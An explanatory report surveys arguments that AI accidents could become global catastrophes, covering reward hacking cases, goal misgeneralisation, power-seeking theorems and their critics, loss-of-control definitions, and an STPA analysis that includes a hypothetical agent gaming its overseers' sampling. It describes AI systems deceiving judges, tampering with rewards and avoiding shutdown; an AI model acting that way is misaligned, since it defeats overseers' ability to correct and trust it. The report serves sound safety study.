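# Accident risks from advanced AI as global catastrophic risks

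## What an AI accident is and when it would be a global catastrophe

An artificial intelligence (AI) accident is harm that an AI system causes without its builders or users intending it. Most known accidents are local, such as a chatbot citing a court case that does not exist or a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, argued that accidents with much more capable systems could be global catastrophes. The post explained why Karnofsky's employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was about to make AI a major priority.

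The claim has four parts, and they do not stand or fall together.

Karnofsky thought a globally catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of "transformative AI", meaning AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI systems of 2016 did not meet this definition. He estimated with "moderate robustness" that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, but with high robustness only that it was at least 1%.

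On prevention, Karnofsky had found substantial (though far from universal) concern in the field, and no clear argument for confidence that the risks would be easy to address. In the preceding months, Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual circle for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. A few prominent people who might have been strong sceptics declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not given the question much time, so their failure to offer a reassuring argument is weak evidence that none exists. Karnofsky also had technical reasons to doubt that the risks would be easy to address, chiefly that dangerous behaviour might appear only in complex real-world use and never in testing.

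Karnofsky also called the risk difficult to summarise. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report under the same title, had already described one version of the argument that way. The last part is that society would find it harder to anticipate the risks, prepare for them and adapt if AI capabilities improved rapidly and unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought such progress could happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses, and he applied the point about pace to deliberate misuse as well as to accidents.

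Karnofsky's "rough impression" was that a catastrophic accident did not have a high overall likelihood, given the precautions he expected people to take. He reported very large differences of opinion and could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year or so. One of his reservations was that preventing truly catastrophic accidents might prove relatively easy. Because his case rested on the size of the stakes, a critic would have to show that the chance of such an accident is negligible, not just low, or that prevention will be easy.

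### Accident, misuse and structural risk

A month after Karnofsky's post, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that supplied the vocabulary for technical work on the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident in two ways. The first is unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The second is a case in which a designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results". Karnofsky recommended the paper in a short note of the same title (2016) and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

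A harm can be unintended without being unexpected. A company that puts a car on the road knowing that it will sometimes fail does not intend a death, but it can hardly call one unexpected. Much of the later disagreement over the word "accident" comes from this distinction.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning fast will knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by switching off its own vision. The vision example is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured target in a way that defeats its purpose. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but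 it cannot ask the staff about every object, so it extrapolates from a few answers. Third, the objective may be right but the learning poor. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while experimenting, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The factory example involves context change, a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use.

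Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people who use AI to do damage on purpose, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. For some years analysts sorted all AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, the bad actor or the faulty machine. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They proposed a third category, structural risk, which is harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single failure or culprit. Their historical parallel is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables made mobilisation fast and all-or-nothing, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on a war that few wanted, even though the trains ran as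 their builders intended.

Karnofsky had also given less attention to a class of "other risks", such as job losses from automation, partly because he expected such harms to build gradually. The main example in Zwetsloot and Dafoe does not fit that expectation. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could lead to nuclear war even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one.

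### Training by reward, and agents

The way developers make an AI system helps explain how it can do harm that nobody asked for. A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it rather than write its behaviour out as rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with guidance from more than 100 experts, developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it a broad base of information. They then refine it, in part through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

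The procedure repeats three steps a great many times. The model produces an output, a scoring method rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's connections to make highly rated outputs more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings may come from people judging which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether a piece of mathematics or computer code is correct.

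The outcome depends on the rating, which is a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. The gap between the two hardly matters in a video game. Karnofsky used the example of a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play many Atari games very well, with the game score as its reward. He then gave a hypothetical in which a later system could act outside the game and was good enough at learning. That system might get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and avoiding shutdown or repair for as long as possible. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem its designers had set, but it would also be a case of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. It could happen without malice, and even if the system understood what people wanted, as long as the target was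 flawed and the system was capable enough to exploit the flaw.

An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking actions of its own. Developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or the controls of a computer, and a user states the goal, often in ordinary language. The agent plans a step, carries it out and uses the result to plan the next. When a chatbot gives advice, a person usually decides whether to act on it and so has a chance to catch an error before it does harm. An agent may send a payment or delete files before anyone checks. Amodei and colleagues made the same point in 2016 about machines that control industrial processes, which can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

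### What would make an accident global

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how severe the harm must be. The definition closest to Karnofsky's claim is in Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), which covers risks that could change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* defines a global catastrophe as an event that endangers billions of people. A US federal statute published on govinfo counts events that significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. Looser definitions include the Second World War. From here on, "global catastrophic risk" means a risk of harm severe enough to damage human welfare across the world, which includes extinction but also considerably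 less severe harm.

A self-driving car with a faulty vision system endangers whoever is in front of it, and the danger ends when the car stops. For an AI accident to be a global catastrophe, the danger would have to reach people around the world and continue even after any one machine stopped.

For an AI accident to be a global catastrophe, one fault would have to do harm in many places. Bengio and colleagues note that agents running on the same underlying model or using the same tools may all fail in the same way, and that when agents work together, an error by one can pass to the others. They add that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited in early 2026.

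Speed would make an accident worse. Agents leave people fewer chances to step in, and Open Philanthropy observed in 2015 that systems that learn from experience and run much faster than people might change too quickly to manage by trial and error. Speed is probably not required, though, because a slow accident could also grow very large if nobody noticed it, or if by then people depended on the systems too much to switch them off.

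The means of stopping the accident would also have to fail, as they would in a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it. The systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They must have a propensity to use those capabilities to undermine control. And people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can act through and what permissions it has. An agent with access to cloud computing has many more opportunities than a customer service chatbot. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find outcomes as extreme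 as human extinction plausible, while others doubt that AI will ever have the necessary capabilities, or expect monitoring to catch the danger in time.

That definition covers what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control. They distinguish it from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for too many important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control itself as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, such as keeping a population fed. People can lose that ability through disruption alone, even if no AI takes charge and the systems involved are far below superintelligence. This usefully corrects the idea that a catastrophe requires a machine that outwits everybody. But the definition is too broad for the extreme case, because it implies that people have been losing control to varying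 degrees for a long time. From here on, this report uses "loss of control" in the narrower sense. Even in that sense, loss of control is not always an accident, since someone could instruct a system to escape human control, which would be misuse.

### The dispute over the word "accident"

In March 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody intended her death, but many people could have foreseen the danger. Commentators at first blamed a technical failure in the car's vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations found the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting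 the unit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) adds that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that managers could review the safety drivers' behavior but rarely did, and attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture".

AI safety researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) that this pattern is normal. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by default, as with any technology whose harms fall on outsiders. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and absolves those responsible. Calling it misuse is also wrong, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world; people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He later clarified that he mainly objected to treating the two words as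 a dichotomy, which leaves out the structural causes he thinks account for most of the danger.

Several readers of Krueger's post replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned a great deal of blame. Rohin Shah cited the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents while holding Boeing responsible. Shah thought the word "structural" excuses everyone, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

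The critics are right about how the word "accident" is used, at least in engineering, though another commenter noted that road safety specialists have been giving it up for much the same reason as Krueger. Krueger has the stronger case on remedies, and the Uber crash supports it, because more careful engineers would have faced the same competitors and the same chief executive. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case, but still wanted a word for catastrophes that the builders did not want, because newcomers readily assume that an AI disaster must have a villain.

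In the rest of this report, "accident" means any harm from an AI system that neither its developers nor its users intended, including harm that somebody foresaw, harm through negligence and harm with structural causes. It also includes misalignment, which some writers treat as a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) limits accidents to cases where people or systems cause harm without realising the consequences. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a similar three-way division but doubts that it helps much with specific scenarios. Some cases are hard to classify. If a would-be dictator builds an AI system to seize power and it turns on everyone, including the builder, the motive fits misuse, but the builder did not intend the catastrophe, so it counts as an accident. If two countries' military systems each do what their generals ask and together wipe out humanity,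 no system has failed, and the risk is structural.

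## The view that capable systems with the wrong goals could cause catastrophe

The best-known argument that an AI accident could be a global catastrophe is about goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has raised similar concerns. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems come to pursue goals that differ from what people want, because developers specify the goal badly or because training produces a different one.
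2. The more capable a system is, the more ways it finds to achieve its goal, including ways that its designers did not foresee and would have forbidden.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a capable system has a reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it.
4. A system that could do this on a large enough scale might take control away from people, without any malice towards them.

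Thorstad (2026) quotes an example from Russell in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument. In the example, people ask a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test millions of compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure.

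Words like "goal" can suggest that a machine has feelings or ambitions. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by writing of "aims" in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a later essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He used the word in the sense that the chess program Deep Blue aims for checkmate. It calculates where each move could lead and picks moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. An AI assistant told to find a great television at a great price might plan in the same way, with emails, payments and computer code as its moves, and deceiving a seller could turn out to help its plan.

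The essay argues that disaster is more likely than not if developers train powerful enough systems by trial and error, much as they do now, and take no specific measures to prevent it. This is compatible with his far less alarming impression in 2016 that a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, because he was then counting on precautions. He also conceded that "there's an awful lot going on in those assumptions".

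### Badly specified and badly learned goals

A developer can reward the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system whose developers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but it learned to steer in circles, continually picking up points without winning.

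A system can still learn the wrong behavior when people judge its performance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a claw. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it.

The Cold Takes essay explains why this could get worse with more capable systems. Suppose a human judge rates a system's answers and is sometimes wrong. Answers that merely please the judge earn the same reward as honest ones when the judge is right, and more when the judge is wrong. Training therefore favours pleasing the judge, at least in a system capable of learning the difference. If a panel of auditors were added, the system would have to please the auditors instead.

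A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a toy environment that Ngo and colleagues describe, a system was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth having. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned a goal that matched the reward only in the training environment, and it pursued that goal quite competently after the environment changed.

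The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training with plenty of spare keys might have fixed the key collector's behaviour, but more varied races would not have fixed the boat's, because it had found an effective way to earn the reward its developers actually offered. Making a system more capable does not correct a wrong goal either. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a system plans with a mistaken measure of success, a more accurate model of the world may only help it pursue the wrong result more competently.

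Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but doubts that they will be bad enough. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no cause for worry. Many of the published examples involve very simple systems, whereas a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, as in Russell's example. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

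This is weak evidence, because a system may understand what people prefer without being motivated to act on it, as Ngo and colleagues had already noted. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it knows the right answer, but shows much less about what it would do when the wrong action earns a higher score.

Language models exploit flawed rewards despite their moral knowledge. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned to take shortcuts in mathematical reasoning instead of solving the problems. The main directions in which training adjusted the models' connections shifted substantially more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. When the researchers confined training to directions taken from a clean reference, the shortcuts appeared later and the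 models kept more of their ability to do the real task. The delay is useful, but a clean reference may be hard to obtain for tasks on which people cannot tell honest work from a shortcut.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes recent evidence that reward hacking is "highly generalizable", so a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may cheat on others. This makes the small examples harder to dismiss as isolated cases, although taking a shortcut on a maths problem is still very far from disempowering humanity.

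### Why a small omission can do great harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that a slightly wrong goal can do serious harm when it leaves something out.

Two goods, x and y, share a budget of 10, so y = 10 − x. Their true value to people is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and running out of either good is disastrous. But the developer tells the system to maximise only ln x.

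| x | y | Proxy: ln x | True value: ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

As x rises from 1 to 5, the system makes people better off, and the developer has good reason to be satisfied with the proxy. Beyond x = 5, each increase in the proxy takes more value from people than it adds. Moving a small amount of the budget from y to x adds value at a rate of 1/x and removes it at a rate of 1/y. At x = 9, the gain is about 0.11 per unit and the loss is 1. At x = 9.99, the gain is still about 0.1, but the loss is 100. The proxy cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.303, so hardly anything is left to gain. The true value has no lower limit, and a system that keeps making tiny improvements in the proxy will keep reducing the true value.

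In the general version, the world has some number of attributes that people care about, and more of each is always better. Limited resources prevent all of them from rising for ever. The proxy covers some of the attributes but not all, and the system pushes it as close to its maximum as the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the true value will then eventually fall below any level one cares to choose, whichever attributes the developer puts in the proxy and whatever method the system uses, on two conditions:

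- For any level of value, the states of the world that are both feasible and at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough to do the damage.

The example meets both conditions if each good is measured by its logarithm, but it is easy to change the example so that it no longer does. If the true value were x + y, every division of the budget would be equally good, and maximising x would do no harm. The set of feasible states at a given level of value would then be unbounded, and so not compact. If instead the true value stayed the same but a law kept y from falling below 1, the system would stop at x = 9, with a true value of 2.20. People would be worse off than at the best point, where the value is 3.22,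 but the loss would be limited.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

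They also found two ways to avoid this problem. If the system leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, gains in the proxy are real gains, but it is difficult to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, as long as the system does not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder people from changing its goal.

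The theorem applies to systems that pursue one fixed goal as far as possible, but people usually change a goal if they can see it going wrong. The theorem therefore does not establish that a flawed goal leads to catastrophe. The argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to think that a capable system would resist correction.

### Power as a means to most goals

Bostrom's reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that intermediate goals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources help achieve a very wide range of final goals. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that tries to prove mathematical theorems. Wealth is not one of its final goals, but the system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

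The Cold Takes essay acknowledges that controlling the world would not help a system whose aim was to sit in a chair for five minutes or to win a chess championship fairly. But Karnofsky suspected that developers would tend to weed out systems with modest aims. For example, a system whose unintended aim was to double its computing power would do good work while it waited for an opportunity. Once it achieved its aim, it would stop being useful, and its developers would replace it. After many rounds of this, the systems still in use would tend to be those with aims that are hard to satisfy. Karnofsky found this part of his case less convincing than the rest, and wrote that more detailed discussions of it "tend to be short of conclusive".

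A system would also need the means to act. Bales and colleagues describe several ways it could gain power. It might be far better than people at persuasion, invention or trading, or it might be no cleverer than a capable person but exist in enormous numbers, because software is easy to copy. People might also hand over power willingly because the systems are useful. Ngo and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI assistants take on more and more important decisions, including decisions about the design of their successors, until they effectively control large corporations.

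AI systems could cause such a catastrophe without being hostile to people. In its 2015 report, Karnofsky's organisation compared people living alongside much more powerful AI to other species living alongside people. The welfare of many animals now depends on human decisions, and competition for resources often harms them even when nobody intends it.

### Systems that are not agents, or only corrupt their own reward

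The same 2015 report pointed out that AI might not take the form this argument requires. It seems that people could lose control only of a system that considers a very broad range of actions, predicts their consequences and picks the highest-scoring one. A narrower system could analyse scientific papers and propose experiments without any skill in strategy or persuasion, and might change the world a great deal before anyone built a broader one. According to Bales and colleagues, the researcher Eric Drexler has gone further and argued that advanced AI without goals of its own is possible and desirable.

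The usual reply is that people will build agents anyway. Joe Carlsmith, who has put probabilities on each step of a similar argument, thinks that systems with goals will be better at complex tasks in the real world. Developers may therefore build them on purpose, or produce goal-directed behaviour unintentionally by training a system on hard tasks. Drexler may well be right about what is possible, but his objection has held up poorly as a forecast, because developers already turn language models into agents of the kind described earlier. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that such systems can replace human labour and so could be worth a great deal of money.

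Bostrom thought that even a system that tampered with its own reward, as in Karnofsky's Atari hypothetical, could be dangerous. Researchers call such tampering wireheading. A wireheading system might have no further use for the rest of the world, which offers some hope that it would harm only itself. But in a passage that Karnofsky's organisation quoted in 2015, Bostrom uses a wireheading AI as an example of an agent that turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure to serve its goal.

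What happens after a system sets its own reward to the maximum depends on exactly what it maximises. If it maximises only the current reading, it has nothing left to do, and its owners have a broken machine. If it maximises the total of all future rewards, it still has a reason to keep people from switching it off or resetting the number. It is therefore reasonable to hope that systems with only short-term goals would be harmless in this situation, but developers who want agents for long projects have a reason to train systems with long-term goals.

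### The dispute over power-seeking

Most of the recent philosophical criticism concerns the claim that capable systems would seek power. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give that claim a mathematical basis, using a model that Thorstad describes in detail. They defined an agent's power in a given position, roughly, as how well the agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They proved that having more options tends to mean having more power, and that for most rewards, keeping options open is at least as good as closing them off. "Most" has a technical meaning here, based on shuffling a set of rewards among the possible outcomes and counting how many shuffles favour each choice.

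For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or enter a room where it can settle into any of three others. If the four outcomes have different rewards, assigned at random, shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of cases. In the rest, a sufficiently patient agent would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe must show more than that power would be useful for many goals. It must also show that many agents would pursue power and, a much stronger claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other things matter too.

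Real systems also do not get their goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Thorstad places a high value on helping an old lady across the street and a very low one on robbing her. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that favour crime, but neither fact makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime. Counting outcomes also gives odd results. If the single shutdown outcome were replaced with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents would choose Dreamland. If they would, designers have an easy fix. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour.

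In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that arguments for this view tend to imagine a system wise enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon similarly argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity in the past without revising their goals in this way.

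Tarsney replied to the 2024 paper with a partial defence that drops some of the special assumptions of Turner's model but still assumes that the agent maximises its expected success. In this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. Tarsney proved that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer more power, under several precise definitions of power.

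Tarsney also proved that this result is limited, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power at all. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving even odds on the other two. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds exactly one outcome bad should take the first option and rule that outcome out, which guarantees a good result instead of a 4/5 chance of one. An agent that finds exactly one outcome good should take the second, which gives that outcome a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Predicting which option an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

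An agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents would be tempted to seek that power, unless they already expected a very good result or stood to lose a great deal by trying. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power. The danger would therefore be greatest with systems much more capable than everyone around them, which is also the case Bostrom had in mind.

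This reply does not answer Thorstad's main objection, because Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Whether the objection holds depends on which goals training produces, and Bales and colleagues urge both sides to pay more attention to that question. Thorstad expects a capable system to learn enough morality from imperfect training to see that disempowering humanity is wrong. But the Cold Takes essay argues that developers can punish only the power grabs they notice and can stop, so a system may learn to hold back only when someone could catch it. Ngo and colleagues add that a system with some good goals may still find gaps in them, as a system with an incomplete proxy does.

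The critics have shown that the theorems do not establish that a catastrophe will happen, or even that one is likely. This seriously weakens the view that disaster is the default outcome, but it does less damage to Karnofsky's 2016 claim, which required only a non-negligible chance. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, but writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about".

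## The view that complex systems and organisations produce the worst accidents

Another school of thought attributes accidents to how the parts of a system, including the people who run it, affect one another. On this view, a catastrophic accident might not require an AI with the wrong goals, or even a very capable one.

The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and bring the system down. "Normal" means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent.

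Perrow blamed such accidents on the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot work out in time. In a tightly coupled system, one failure spreads to the next part before people can step in. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, notes that many healthcare organisations are complex in this sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

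At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of valves in the emergency water lines, so the operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed. The tag did harm only because the valve was closed, and the closed valve would have been a much smaller problem if the operators had noticed it.

Perrow thought that safety systems could add as much risk as they removed, according to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation research. Every safeguard is one more part that can fail or confuse an operator. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins summarises the advice as limiting the damage a failure can do instead of adding more complicated fixes. One way is to divide a system into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

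Even on Perrow's account, many of the worst accidents were preventable, so the theory explains fewer disasters than one might expect. Perrow does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge did not try hard to be safe. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow also blames management for the Bhopal gas leak and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and thinks complexity and coupling only made such disasters worse.

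### Organisations that avoid disaster

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems with very few disasters. Their staff report small mistakes and near misses without fear of punishment, managers treat each one as the possible start of something worse, and everyone practises for surprises.

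This research suggests that good practice can make accidents very rare, while Perrow held that it cannot rule them out. The historical record can't easily show which view is right, because a long run without a disaster may reflect skill or luck. The disagreement matters more as the stakes rise, because a very low accident rate is good enough for an airline but may not be for a system whose first serious accident could be global.

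AI developers could copy many of these habits, but a carrier crew has the advantage of repeating similar operations thousands of times with machines that engineers understand. AI developers can't fully explain how their models work, and they often replace a model within months. Systems that seem to have mastered a task can also have serious flaws. For example, amateurs learned to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting a weakness that nobody had noticed.

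Simple mistakes can also have strange results. While cleaning up code, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a language model's reward, so training rewarded the text that people liked least. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and the model learned to write sexually explicit and hateful text. The harm was trivial, but the mistake did not depend on competitive pressure or on a model with its own goals.

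### Accidents as failures of control

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which safety is a matter of control. A controller, such as a team of operators, tries to keep a process within safe limits. The controller acts on the process, receives feedback and relies on its own understanding of how the process works. If that understanding is out of date, an accident can happen even though every part works as designed.

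STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a way of looking for such accidents in advance. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They map who or what controls each part, and what information comes back.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Operators might fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time.
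4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified plot. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with other intelligence. One unsafe action would be to leave a failing agent in service.

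Some of the scenarios involve a deceptive agent, such as one that predicts which chats the overseers will sample and follows instructions only on those. In others, which need no deception, the overseers depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its errors, or plotters adopt new code words while an update is still awaiting approval. In another, the agent has found better signs of a plot than the overseers' keywords. The overseers notice that it is ignoring some keywords and mistakenly correct it, which makes them more likely to miss a bomb.

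Barrett and colleagues also describe how control can decay. People may relax safety rules because nothing has gone wrong for a while, even if they were only lucky. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. Following Leveson, Barrett and colleagues warn against fixing only what set off the accident, because the organisation that let the weaknesses develop would stay the same.

The case is invented, so it shows how overseers could lose control but not how likely that is. Barrett and colleagues also cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert hidden security holes and found that the method can reveal causes that less structured analysis may miss. Their own analysis leaves out harm from interactions between separate systems, which could matter a great deal in a global accident.

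### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, interactions between automated trading systems produced one of the fastest falls in the history of the US stock market. The systems were much simpler than modern AI, but the crash is unusually well documented. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

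Markets were already falling on news of the European debt crisis when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed. It sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many.

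| New York time | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade at very high speed, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | These traders sell many of their contracts. Volume rises, so the program sells faster. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The traders' computers rapidly pass contracts back and forth. They trade over 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by a further 1.7%. |
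| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at reasonable prices. |

The program used volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales. When the traders' computers traded the same contracts among themselves, volume rose although there were hardly any new buyers. At the worst point, outstanding orders to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

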